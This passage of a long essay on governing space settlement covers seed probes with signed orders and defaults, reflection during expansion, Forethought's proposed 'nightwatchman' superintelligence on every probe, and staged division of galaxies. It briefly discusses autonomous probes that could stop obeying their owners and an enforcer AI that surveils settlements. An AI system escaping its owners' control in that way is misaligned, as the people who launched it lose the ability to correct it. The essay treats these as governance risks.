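In the earlier launch example, launching at once was worth 55 and launching after a period of thought was worth 82. With a 33% chance of extinction during the wait, waiting is also worth 55. If the civilization sends seeds before it waits, and they develop their sites under the original aims if the civilization at home dies out, the result is worth 0.67 × 82 + 0.33 × 55, or about 73. This ignores the cost of the seeds and anything that goes wrong with them. If the seeds leave their sites empty instead, the result is worth 55, the same as waiting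 without sending them.

That favours the original aims as a default when the wrong values would still produce something worth having. If the wrong values would produce a future worth −100, the original aims are no better on average than an empty galaxy, and anyone who feared an outcome worse than −100 would choose the empty galaxy. People who disagree about how bad mistaken values could be will therefore also disagree about the default, though different galaxies could have different defaults.

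The home civilization could send a regular signal that means only "still here", so that a probe could tell whether its makers had died out or were still deliberating. The probe would apply its default if the signal stopped for, say, a million years. Waiting that long wastes little starlight and gives a collapsed civilization time to rebuild its transmitter. For probes in distant galaxies, the builders would have to allow for the expansion of space, which lengthens the gaps between signals and eventually cuts them off even if the home civilization is thriving.

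Any default also gives someone a reason to sabotage the transmitter. If the probes pursue their original aims when no instructions arrive, a faction that likes those aims could get them carried out across the universe by blocking transmissions from home. People who want the galaxies left empty would have the same incentive if the default were to do nothing. A longer waiting period makes sabotage harder, because the saboteurs have to stop everyone else from transmitting the whole time.

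### Slow probes that faster ones can overtake

In a discussion of a 2019 essay on starship design, one reader suggested a version that needs no signed orders, in which a civilization sends probes slow enough to catch. If it later changed its mind about the distant galaxies, it could use more energy to send a faster fleet with different instructions. Otherwise, the slow probes would carry on.

The option to overtake a slow probe lasts a long time. If the probe travels to Andromeda at half the speed of light, a fleet travelling at 99% could leave almost 2.5 million years later and still get there first. If people reflected for 10,000 years before sending the fleet, it would still arrive first everywhere more than about 10,000 light-years away, including every other large galaxy.

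The essay's author replied that if faster probes are available, they should be sent even if their instructions are identical, because the benefit of arriving earlier far exceeds the resources the probes use. That would make it pointless to send slow probes that can be caught later. The reply is right about a civilization that is safe and already sure of its values, but the proposal was for one that might change its mind. If that civilization dies out, its slow probes still arrive and carry out its original aims, and if it survives and learns something that changes those aims, it can catch the probes and replace them.

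Slow probes insure only part of the universe, since they can reach far fewer galaxies than fast ones. They also give no protection against rivals, because anyone with faster ships could overtake them, including a faction that seizes power during the reflection. Seeds travelling near light speed could be hard to overtake, but their owners would still have to trust the signatures.

### What the launch has already decided

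Seed probes leave open what will happen in the galaxies, but their builders have to choose before launch who will decide. They must pick the keyholders, how many signatures an instruction needs, and what the probes do by default. Anyone without a key at launch, such as a poor country or a mind that does not yet exist, would depend on the keyholders to admit them later. The builders could write a rule for adding keyholders, but they would be choosing that rule as well.

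Whoever launches the probes would also have to decide what they should do about life they find. In the 2019 discussion, another reader worried that probes could destroy young alien civilizations or prevent future ones from appearing, and that merely taking resources might do harm. The launchers would have to decide before a probe lands whether it may occupy a planet inhabited by microbes, which depends on the kind of moral question that the reflection was supposed to settle.

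*The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by a philosopher who posts on the EA Forum as Caleb, classes launching self-replicating probes as effectively irreversible and argues that a civilization should not take such steps until it has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. Probes that hold a site and wait add no new sufferers while the galaxy stays undeveloped, but each can build on the scale of a star system, so someone would have to demonstrate that it will hold back. A probe that can keep out an invader with equal technology can also keep out its owners, so they could not expect to retake the site if it stopped obeying them.

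The builders could first test a probe at a nearby star. They could send it a false order, then a pair of conflicting orders, and then stop transmitting for a long time. If the star were 100 light-years away, they would learn each result about two centuries later. These tests would expose many design faults, but they would provide much less evidence about whether the probe would still obey after a million years.

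## Reflecting while already expanding

Seed probes depend on people at home to finish thinking and send orders. A ship could instead carry its own thinkers, who would keep examining their values after the launch and decide for themselves what to build. The civilization could then begin expanding before agreeing on what the settlements are for.

### Separating thought from competition

Christiano's 2021 essay makes the general case for thinking and expanding at the same time. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and resolve their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, build infrastructure, campaign and fight wars. People under competitive pressure tend to adopt whatever beliefs and habits help them win, even ones they would reject on reflection. Someone who stops to think may keep better values but lose the resources to act on them.

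In Christiano's example, two rivals who agree to stop competing while they think would also have to halt much of the economy, because growth during the pause could give one of them an advantage later. As a stopgap, Christiano suggests that AI systems protect each rival and gather resources for them while they think at their own pace. Once the rivals know what they want, they tell the AI systems how to use the resources. If this works, thinking slowly does not reduce a rival's share.

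It works only if the AI systems really serve their owners and can compete as well as anyone else's. The second condition is called the strategy-stealing assumption, because it supposes that people with good values can copy any tactic their rivals use. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith suspects that this assumption is false in important ways. People with good values may refuse to lie, or may have fragile human bodies to protect. Rivals who don't care whether their descendants share their values don't have to spend resources keeping those values from drifting, and rivals who never ask whether their tactics cause suffering can act sooner.

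Christiano also doubts that anyone can separate the two activities completely. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to think well, but each can use the conversation to manipulate the other. And once Alice knows she has won, she has less reason to compromise. Christiano suggests that they could avoid learning who was ahead until they had made a deal, or divide the resources later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing. In space, distance would help with the first option, because nobody at home could know which ships had succeeded until reports came back.

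### Who would travel

The reader who suggested signed orders to Christiano also listed three ways to do the thinking aboard the ships. The simplest is to copy the brains of a few leaders or owners and let them decide on their own. A more ambitious version adds copies of everyone they might want to consult. In the most ambitious, the copies work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck, and each ship carries it out.

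Christiano was broadly optimistic about these options. He thought people could easily buy part of every ship and put a delegate they trusted on board, perhaps a copy of the enhanced mind that represented them at home. The delegate could share power or advise whoever held it.

Nobody can copy a mind yet, but if someone could, the copies would be fairly easy to store. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* cites estimates of hundreds of terabytes for a human brain and hundreds of petabytes for a gram of DNA, so a gram could hold about a thousand people. Storing ten billion people would take about ten tonnes of DNA. That is far more than the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, but most of the people could follow by radio or on later ships.

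Ships carrying identical programs could work out Earth's bargain on board and reach the same decision, even in galaxies that can never exchange the messages ordinary discussion requires. A program that starts from the same data gives the same answer wherever it runs. However, the ships would have to ignore everything they learned after launch, because different evidence could lead to different answers. Any error in the program would also affect every galaxy. And if people at home had enough computing power, they could run the program before launch instead of leaving it to the ships.

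### How fast the passengers think

Christiano guesses that minds on computers might think a million times as fast as humans, which would greatly weaken the case for reflecting while expanding. Such minds would get through 10,000 years of thought in less than four days. In that time, a ship travelling at 99% of light speed would get only about 20 times as far away as Neptune, so the civilization would lose almost nothing by keeping the ship at home until the thinking was done.

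The voyage is more useful for reflection if the travellers think at human speed. In a short EA Forum post, Andrew Kao points out that travellers may spend thousands, millions or billions of years in transit, and suggests that they could hold the long reflection then. They could also reorganize their society as they saw fit, which might help them make moral progress.

Travelers on fast ships get less of this time than the distances suggest, because clocks on board run slow. At 99% of light speed, a trip of 10 million light-years takes 10.1 million years by clocks at home but 1.4 million by clocks on the ship. At 99.99%, it takes about 140,000 years on the ship. A living crew on the slower ship would still go through about 57,000 generations of 25 years each. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (Crawford 2015) lists confining people on cramped ships for generations among the moral problems of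 interstellar travel.

Passengers stored as data could stay inactive during the flight and think after they arrived, when they would have a star's energy. The flight would then matter mainly because nobody could start building until it ended.

Kao adds that travellers who decided that settling space was wrong could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves. Turning back is hard for a ship that carries only enough fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 3.2-kilogram antimatter rocket that can just stop a 30-gram payload from 99% of light speed. A rocket that could stop the same payload, return it at the same speed and stop it again would have to weigh about 36 tonnes, because each of the three manoeuvres multiplies the starting mass by the same factor. The travellers could refuel at their destination, but they would have to start building there to do it.

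Self-destruction takes fewer resources, but it would remove only the ships whose passengers had decided against settlement. If 40 ships are heading for the same galaxy and each has an independent 90% chance of giving up, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one carries on and settles the galaxy against the majority's wishes.

People who want to do their own thinking, in their own bodies on Earth, need either a pause or a guarantee that others will not take their share. Christiano's best guess, held without much confidence, was that fast negotiators would agree on such guarantees first. Some people would then send their ships over the following years or decades, as they made up their minds.

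### What settlements could learn by trying

The reader of *For A Deep Reflection* who distrusts long, untested arguments also briefly defends moral reflection alongside expansion. The reader opposes reflection that would delay expansion much, partly because everyone might die in the meantime.

Separate settlements could try many things at once. Crawford connects this with John Stuart Mill's "different experiments of living" and with the novelist Olaf Stapledon's hope for a "commonwealth of worlds" that would pool their experience. Crawford fears that a single unified culture would stagnate, even one spread across the whole solar system.

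In a 1948 lecture discussed in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012), Stapledon held that people must decide what humanity should do with itself before they decide what to do with the planets. His own answer, that humanity should become more aware of the universe and respond to it creatively, was very general. Settlers could agree on this aim before they left and still disagree about nearly everything else, so his view allows a good deal of experiment.

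Experiments would help most with practical questions, such as whether people flourish under a certain kind of government. They would not settle the dispute between the total and critical-level views of population, because supporters of the two views could agree on how happy everyone was in every settlement and still disagree about which settlement was best. Building a world of simulated minds also would not reveal whether those minds felt anything, unless people already knew what evidence to look for.

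The settlers' children would also be subjects in experiments they had not chosen, and they might have no practical way to leave. Crawford asks whether colonies founded as liberal democracies would become dictatorships or break up into warring states, and whether outsiders should respect their independence if they did. Other colonies could learn from a failed one, but that would do little for the people living in it.

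### Whether thinking needs competition

Christiano is uneasy about completely protecting people from competition. One person might never bother to decide what to do with their resources. A community that reasons badly might settle on an absurd plan, and someone careless might build a dangerous AI. Competition would normally shrink such people's share, but his scheme would preserve it. He suggests keeping some safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

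Wei Dai, who years later proposed a long period of correction, replied that competition may be the reason human deliberation has got as far as it has. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, he thinks, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, because people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. He guessed that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value.

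Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He guessed that about 10% of the value would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might prevent half of the first kind but few of the second. On those figures, about 5% more of the value would be lost without competition. Neither man had data to estimate the loss, and Dai's examples of decline came from recent political arguments, which cannot show that a decline is permanent.

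If Dai is right, a long voyage is a bad setting for reflecting on values. A crew with a guaranteed site and no neighbours could believe almost anything for a million years at no disadvantage, provided it kept the ship working. Settlers racing each other at the frontier would face plenty of competition, but it would favour speed and good engineering without discouraging cruelty to minds that could not fight back.

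### Selection against settlers who stop to think

Stopping to think slows settlers less when their stops are farther apart. Suppose they travel in hops of 10 light-years at half the speed of light and need 40 years at each stop to build new ships, so each hop takes 60 years. A group that also spends 1,000 years thinking at every stop would take 1,060 years per hop and spread about 18 times as slowly as a group that doesn't. With hops of 10 million light-years at 99% of light speed, the same 1,000-year pauses would slow the group by only about 0.01%.

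In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) models a frontier of independent settlements, where even small differences in speed eventually matter. He argues that the kinds of settlers who come to dominate will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If they agreed beforehand who would get which sites, a group would have less to gain by skipping reflection to expand faster.

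Biologists have observed this kind of selection within a few generations. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread across uniform experimental landscapes. In some trials, they disrupted the tendency of far-travelling beetles to collect at the front and breed with each other. After ten generations, the undisturbed populations had spread 8.9% farther than the disrupted ones, and their distances varied 41 times as much from trial to trial. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* adds that the front of an invasion also selects for rapid population growth.

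Unlike beetles, settlers could foresee this effect and agree to prevent it. Near-perfect copying by machines would also leave little variation for selection to act on. But reflection is supposed to change settlers' minds. Some will come to care less about expansion and others more, and those who care more will found more settlements. A civilization that wants its settlers to learn therefore has to accept some of the variation that selection acts on, unless the settlers agree not to found new settlements while they are still reflecting.

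### Drift and building too soon

Even without a race, drift could change everything about the settlements except their habit of expanding. Olson points out that expansion continues as long as the settlers of each galaxy find any reason to settle the next one. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) notes that the values of the first settlers matter a great deal because the settlements will develop independently. With billions of settlements drifting, Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some will go badly wrong.

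The settlements might also fight. Torres argued in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this account of conflict largely flawed, but agrees that any plan for space should consider the risk of vast suffering. The risk of war depends heavily on whether a settlement could defend itself against an attacker from another star, which nobody knows.

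Settlers who build too early may also be unable to act on what they later conclude. If they fill a star system with a trillion barely happy people and are then persuaded of the critical-level view, they can stop adding people, but the trillion already there will want to go on living. The settlers could set most of the system aside until they had decided, but a settlement that began with 1% of the system's resources and grew by 2% a year would need all of them after about 230 years.

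### Ten light-years and ten million

Parallel reflection can work if settlers can hold their site and hear from someone able to correct them while they think, and if they build little and launch no probes before they decide. How easily they can meet these conditions depends on how far away they are. The table compares two settlements reached at 99% of light speed. The limit on exchanges with the farther one comes from Olson's formula.

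| | 10 light-years away | 10 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time by clocks at home | 10.1 years | 10.1 million years |
| Flight time by clocks on board | 1.4 years | 1.4 million years |
| Time for a question and a reply | 20 years | 20 million years |
| Exchanges possible in 10,000 years | 500 | none |
| Exchanges possible in all | no limit | about 830 |
| When home learns the result of a 500-year experiment | 520 years after launch | 20.1 million years after launch |

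Passengers to the nearer settlement have almost no time to think during the voyage, but they can keep thinking after they arrive and reflect jointly with people at home. Their experiments could also inform a decision about the other galaxies, since 520 years is a small part of a 10,000-year wait. The main danger is a launch from the settlement. People at home would see the preparations ten years late, so someone at the settlement would need the power to stop it.

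This holds only for minds that think at roughly human speed. If minds 10 light-years apart thought a million times faster, the 20 years between a question and its answer would feel to them like 20 million years. Their values could drift as far between messages as those of human-speed settlers 10 million light-years apart.

Settlers bound for more distant galaxies would have ample time to think on the way, and another thousand years of thought on arrival would barely slow them down. But home could not correct them in time. They could cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in little more than 100,000 years, so they could develop all of it long before a reply to their first message arrived. Whoever sends them must therefore be willing to leave the whole galaxy to whatever they decide. The settlers could still discuss their plans with one another, since signals can always travel between stars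 in the same galaxy. To put a real check on their decisions, the senders would have to send several groups with different views and make sure that none could develop the galaxy without the others.

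## The 2026 proposals for rules on every probe and staged allocation

Settlers who think for themselves may need correcting, and corrections from home arrive too late. In August 2026 the research group Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that enforces a short common code and otherwise leaves the settlers alone. A month earlier, a group of AI forecasters had published ideas for dividing the galaxies among people, possibly in stages. Both proposals are meant to fix only a few rules before launch, but a rule that protects property can determine far more than it appears to.

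### What the nightwatchman would prevent

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" enforces contracts, protects property, defends its citizens and does nothing else. Forethought's worry is "galactic anarchy", in which every settlement governs itself and answers to nobody. If defence is easier than attack in space, such settlements would have little to fear from conquest. A single rogue settlement could still do three kinds of enormous harm:

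- It could race to seize unclaimed resources and burn much of them on the way.
- It could set off a catastrophe that crosses the galaxy, such as vacuum decay.
- It could create suffering on an astronomical scale, behind defences too strong for outsiders to break.

Distance makes punishment a weak deterrent against all three. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires on Earth have held together when messages took up to about three months, the sailing time from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Vacuum decay would also leave nobody to carry out the punishment.

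Forethought considers it inevitable that some settlements will go badly wrong, by which it means racing and cruelty. It does not consider catastrophes that cross the galaxy inevitable, because physics may not allow anyone to cause one.

### How the code would spread and change

The nightwatchman would need the power to defeat everyone else in its settlement. To keep that advantage, it would monitor the growth of local industry and make sure every new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere. It would require every departing probe to carry a copy of itself, so a settlement founded a million years later by the settlers' descendants would live under the same code. It would also hold departing probes to rules against wasteful racing.

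Settlers could give the nightwatchman other jobs. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who agree that Earl will create blissful minds and Andy will run copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him comply. It might also collect taxes for scientific research or for defence against aliens.

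Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a vote to ban something new or the discovery of another way to destroy the universe. These updates would be subject to the same delays, cut-offs, and risks of stolen keys and coups as orders to seed probes. Forethought expects scientists to identify the physical dangers before anyone leaves the solar system, which would make updates about them unnecessary. Moral discoveries are harder to finish before launch. If people at home later realized that some common practice was a form of torture, distant settlements might continue it for millions of years.

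Forethought credits the idea of a restrained enforcer partly to an EA Forum comment by Avi Parrack, who had long opposed governing space because he feared lock-in and tyranny. Parrack came to think that preventing catastrophe mattered more than he had realized, and suggested "softly" locking in definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that later generations could amend.

### Why the launch might have to wait

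Forethought accepts that its proposal might delay expansion. People would need time to reflect on the code, and technology would need to be close to its limits before anyone could know what the nightwatchmen had to guard against. Very slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could leave earlier because they pose no threat. The rule would apply from the first probe that could win a race for space or trigger a galaxy-wide catastrophe, though nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be.

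Forethought argues that sending the nightwatchmen after the probes would be imprudent, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a late arrival. By the overtaking formula used earlier for faster ships, if a probe travelled at 99% of light speed and a nightwatchman followed 1,000 years later at 99.9%, the nightwatchman would catch up only after about 110,000 light-years, which is more than the width of the Milky Way. If the probe stopped sooner, its settlers could have centuries to prepare before the nightwatchman arrived.

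Waiting for a good design would lose very few galaxies. Enforcing the wait would be the greater difficulty, because one probe without a nightwatchman could defeat the scheme. The wait would therefore need the same kind of authority that Hanson fears in a long reflection. It might be easier to enforce than a general pause, since groups eager to leave could shorten it by helping with the design. But those groups would also have a reason to call the code finished too early, and Forethought offers no test for when people have reflected on it enough.

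### Drawbacks that Forethought admits

The nightwatchman is itself a form of lock-in. Whoever writes the code would have to make it neither too hard nor too easy to update. They would also have to decide how much it covers, since rogue settlements could get around a code that was too narrow. Forethought defends the proposal by arguing that it may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent disaster. The alternatives it considers are filling the universe with a single kind of blissful mind, or letting a wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

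A shared flaw would be worse here than in seed probes, because no settlement could resist its own enforcer. Builders could reduce this risk by using several designs, but each extra design might also be faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. With ten designs, that chance practically disappears, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to almost 10%. Using ten designs would limit an outbreak of cruelty to about a tenth of the settlements. But if vacuum decay were possible, using ten would be a mistake, because one flawed design might be enough to destroy every settlement.

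The required reliability is also extreme. Forethought first asks for 100%, then explains that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, should be far below one. If settlers filled Ord's 20 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, the nightwatchman at each star would need less than a one-in-2 × 10²¹ chance of ever failing. That standard makes sense for disasters that spread. But failing to prevent cruelty at one star, though terrible for the victims there, would leave other settlements unharmed, so a less reliable enforcer would still be worth having.

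The nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance. It would look for superweapons, unauthorized spacecraft and attempts to blind it, and might have to monitor every large industrial facility. Forethought would accept some tax evasion in exchange for more privacy, but no gaps in monitoring for vacuum decay. Preventing suffering could require the most intrusive monitoring. Forethought notes that, from space, a computer running blissful minds would look much like one running copies of Earl. One running tormented minds would presumably look the same, so the nightwatchman would have to inspect the programs themselves.

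Forethought would not trust any current government with this power. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited tasks, and says it would probably oppose its proposal if they could not.

The nightwatchmen could limit the harm from surveillance by switching themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had lost contact with one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance.

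The switch-off would come very late. Given the expected expansion of space, two galaxies 10 million light-years apart would stay in contact for roughly another 130 billion years. Galaxies held together by gravity would never lose contact, so a disaster in the Milky Way could still spread through the Local Group. Forethought also concedes that switching off would not prevent suffering. If most lives come after the switch-off, so could most of the suffering that the nightwatchmen were meant to prevent.

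### Dividing the galaxies in stages

Forethought took the nightwatchman from the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. The scenario's main text leaves out most of the supplement's ideas about space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) attributes this to a fear that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

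In the passage that Forethought quotes, the nightwatchman's job is to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others, so somebody must first decide who owns what. If that division is unfair, a nightwatchman that nobody can defeat makes it permanent.

In an online comment on the plan, UmamiCuboid describes sellable tickets that would give each person about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Another critic says the supplement discusses making owners wait before they sell and mentions distributing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

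With staged allocation, a bad rule for one round would affect only a tenth of the total, and people could correct it before the next. If each later round took ten times as long to arrive as the one before, seven tenths would have owners within ten million years, when only about 0.2% of the galaxies would have become unreachable. The last round would come after ten billion years, too late for about 80% of them. Either the final rounds would have to come sooner, or probes would have to hold the galaxies until they were allocated.

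Even the first stage would be a huge commitment, since a tenth of the reachable universe is about two billion galaxies. One reader of Forethought's proposal would start much smaller, raising everyone's resources tenfold within the solar system, seeing what went wrong, and then raising them tenfold again. Mistakes made nearby would be easier to notice and repair.

The rules on how owners may use their shares are also unfinished. UmamiCuboid thinks bans on slavery and torture are too vague and far too weak, because an owner could obey them and still waste most of a galaxy's potential value. Another reader said the supplement concedes that defining slavery and torture precisely might take serious thought by superintelligent AI. That reader asked why people shouldn't have the AI work out the rest of moral philosophy too, before negotiating the treaty. One of the plan's authors replied that this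 was basically the right approach and that the scenario was meant to sketch what the results might look like. The author also agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy could be very hard.

### Whether tradable shares make inequality permanent

The critic who described the stages objects most strongly to the sale of galaxies. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, some people buy others' galaxies, so wealth held when advanced AI arrives becomes permanent ownership of the cosmos. The critic argues that this differs from ordinary inequality because energy could extend life. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. People who expected such a division would also have a reason to acquire as much as they could beforehand and to fight any safety measure that might delay their gains.

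The price of a galaxy would affect how concentrated ownership became. UmamiCuboid doubts that Earth has enough money to buy out more than a small minority of owners. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, so even if buyers spent all of that, they could pay only $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies, and many owners might refuse. But by one rough estimate, the likely price is between $250 and $25,000. At $250, all the galaxies would cost $5 trillion, or 1% of the world's assets, and a few thousand very rich people could buy most of them.

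Low prices have a precedent in 1990s Russia, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. The comparison is imperfect, because *AI 2040* describes a scenario with a dividend of $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, and people that rich would not have to sell to eat. They could still sell too cheaply, since nobody has experience of owning a galaxy.

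The critic suggests making the shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. The law already treats organs and most pension rights this way. But a ban on sales would block trades that benefit both sides, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an important part of the most likely route to a very good future. One owner might care only about a few nearby stars and another only about the total number of galaxies, and both would gain from a swap. The ban could perhaps allow swaps of one share for another while forbidding sales for money or goods on Earth, which would prevent people from using their present wealth to buy up the cosmos.

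The critic also suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years now, and assigning each further shell of 1,000 light-years later through a competition or a civic process. This would leave far more open than allocating a first tenth, because the inner region contains millions of stars but no other large galaxy. However, the universe is expanding, so some galaxies would move out of reach before they were assigned. About 16.5 million such shells are within reach of light. Assigning one a year would put about 0.3% of the galaxies out of reach, while assigning one a century would lose about a quarter. People could start with the outermost shells, but those contain most of the galaxies, so people would make the largest allocations when they knew least.

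Later rounds would also reward anyone who could multiply claimants. One reader pointed out that people might copy themselves or raise loyal descendants as fast as possible. The critic would count copies as a single claimant, which leaves open how different a copy must become before it counts as a new person. Another reader thought the whole approach would fail because owners of large holdings would use their power to take more, whatever the rules were.

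*AI 2040* also assumes that today's property rights will last, but *On Owning Galaxies* argues that they would not survive the arrival of superintelligence. If that is right, a ticket to two galaxies would be worthless unless something strong enough to enforce it, such as a nightwatchman, already recognized it.

*Carving up the future* warns against dividing anything yet. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty that split the Americas between them, without maps or any knowledge that he had found a new continent. The essay proposes starting with a minimal set of prohibitions that almost everyone could accept, such as no immortal sadistic dictators and no minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. These rules are close to a nightwatchman's code without the property rights.

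### Bargains that are possible only early

Leaving the division open also has a downside. The main example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is a deal between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of winning a contest that would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each cares about proportional gains, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so each side values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000.

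By the essay's calculation, the even split appeals to both sides only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. A side with a 95% chance would demand at least 6,300 units, and a side certain of winning would have no reason to share. If the two sides wait until they know who is ahead, they will no longer both accept an even split.

The size of the gain depends on how much the two sides dislike risk. If each valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, and the even split would be no better. People who care about the total number of galaxies would need another reason to agree to the split, such as avoiding the losses from a race. They could still gain from a different deal in the essay, in which they insure cautious people against a future where space makes nobody rich and receive some of those people's galaxies if space does create wealth.

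A third kind of deal depends on moral uncertainty. Someone who would be especially motivated to do good if there were objective moral facts could trade with someone whose motivation didn't depend on this. The first would receive resources from the second if AI concluded that there were such facts, and give resources to the second if it concluded that there were not. If a long reflection settled the question first, they could no longer make this deal. But people who make it before reflecting may later find that they misunderstood what they were giving up.

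Forethought thinks staged agreements might make a deal between great powers easier to reach. The first stage could cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side is stronger when a staged agreement comes up for review can demand better terms, so both may race to become stronger before then.

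The plan to release a tenth at a time has the same weakness if whoever is in power at each round decides how to divide it. Agreeing on the shares for every round at the start would remove that weakness but give up the chance to correct an unfair division.

Enforcement is difficult too, since no higher authority can hold two great powers to a bargain. They could grow at the same pace, so that neither ever became strong enough to defeat the other, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that would punish cheating. The second option resembles a nightwatchman for the solar system. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

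Forethought suggests safeguards for deals between individuals. The parties might have to pass a test of understanding, and a court or an AI might later cancel deals that were clearly foolish when made. Society could also limit how much anyone may commit early, for example to 10% of their eventual claim, so that a person who lost everything they had staked would keep the other 90%. This compromise between free sale and a complete ban would have protected most of what Russian citizens lost by selling their vouchers.

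### What each proposal fixes early

| Proposal | Fixed early | Left open | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightwatchman on every probe | The first code, its enforcer and who may amend it | How each settlement governs itself | A bad code or a shared flaw |
| Tradable shares for everyone | Who owns what at the start | Who owns it in the end | The rich buy most of it |
| Inalienable shares | Who owns what for good | How owners use their shares | Useful trades become impossible |
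| A tenth at a time | The timetable and the first tenth | Who gets the later tenths | A struggle for power before each round |
| Shells of 1,000 light-years | Ownership of the nearest stars | Nearly everything else | Distant galaxies slip away |
| Early deal between great powers | Each side's share | What each side does with its share | One side breaks the deal |

Several of these proposals could be combined. The United States and China could agree on their shares while the outcome was still uncertain, and each could wait to divide its share among its own people. That would keep most of the benefit of an early bargain without giving individuals galaxies that they might sell too soon. At first, the nightwatchmen would need to enforce only the boundary between the two shares and the short list of prohibitions.

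Such a deal would still exclude everyone who did not negotiate it. The two powers have little need to bargain with a small country that cannot launch probes, and people not yet born cannot bargain at all. The powers would give up little by reserving part of the universe for later claimants, since neither would gain much from the last tenth if it cared mainly about proportional gains. UmamiCuboid likewise doubts that a plan would have to promise the whole universe to people alive now to win their support. But the reserve would need its own trustees, and the nightwatchmen would have to protect it from the powers that built them.

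## Whether the question matters for AI policy now

William MacAskill, who proposed the long reflection, thinks governments should start working on rules for space settlement now, because AI could make settlement possible within decades and whoever arrives first may keep everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) sets out his ideas, though he warns that he has not examined them deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. How much is lost by delaying expansion also matters to a separate dispute over whether to slow AI.

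### Rules that would postpone settlement

MacAskill wants to delay both space settlement and the large-scale use of space resources. Countries could ban ownership of certain resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. They could also start with something weaker, such as a shared norm or a non-binding agreement like the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring space.

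Few governments would accept strict limits on an industry that barely exists. MacAskill therefore suggests "if-then" agreements, which countries sign now but which take effect only after some trigger. One trigger could be the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI does the research that produces better AI and progress speeds up sharply. Another could be the point when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would catch up in only a little over three years, and the signatories might spend much of that time arguing about what counts as part of the space economy.

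MacAskill's simplest proposal is a clause in any new space law or treaty that would make travel beyond the solar system, and ownership of anything there, depend on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He expects little resistance to either. Inspectors would have to open the craft, though, because Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator could easily be hidden inside a scientific probe.

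MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them. If AI makes thought much faster, a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. His precedent is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade other countries to join. He repeats the advice in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, which also lists deep space governance among its priorities.

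Expiry dates work better for permissions than for bans. A government can reissue a mining licence that has lapsed, but nobody can recall a probe launched while a ban has lapsed, even if the lapse lasts only a year. A country that expected to win the race could therefore refuse to renew the ban. The parties could instead keep the ban in force until they agreed on a replacement, and set a date for starting the talks. But then, as Hanson worries, a few of them could prolong the wait for ever.

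MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. He considers it reasonably likely that the rule will be "seizers keepers", and expects widespread settlement to happen perhaps only a few years after people realize it is coming.

### Why the decision could come within decades

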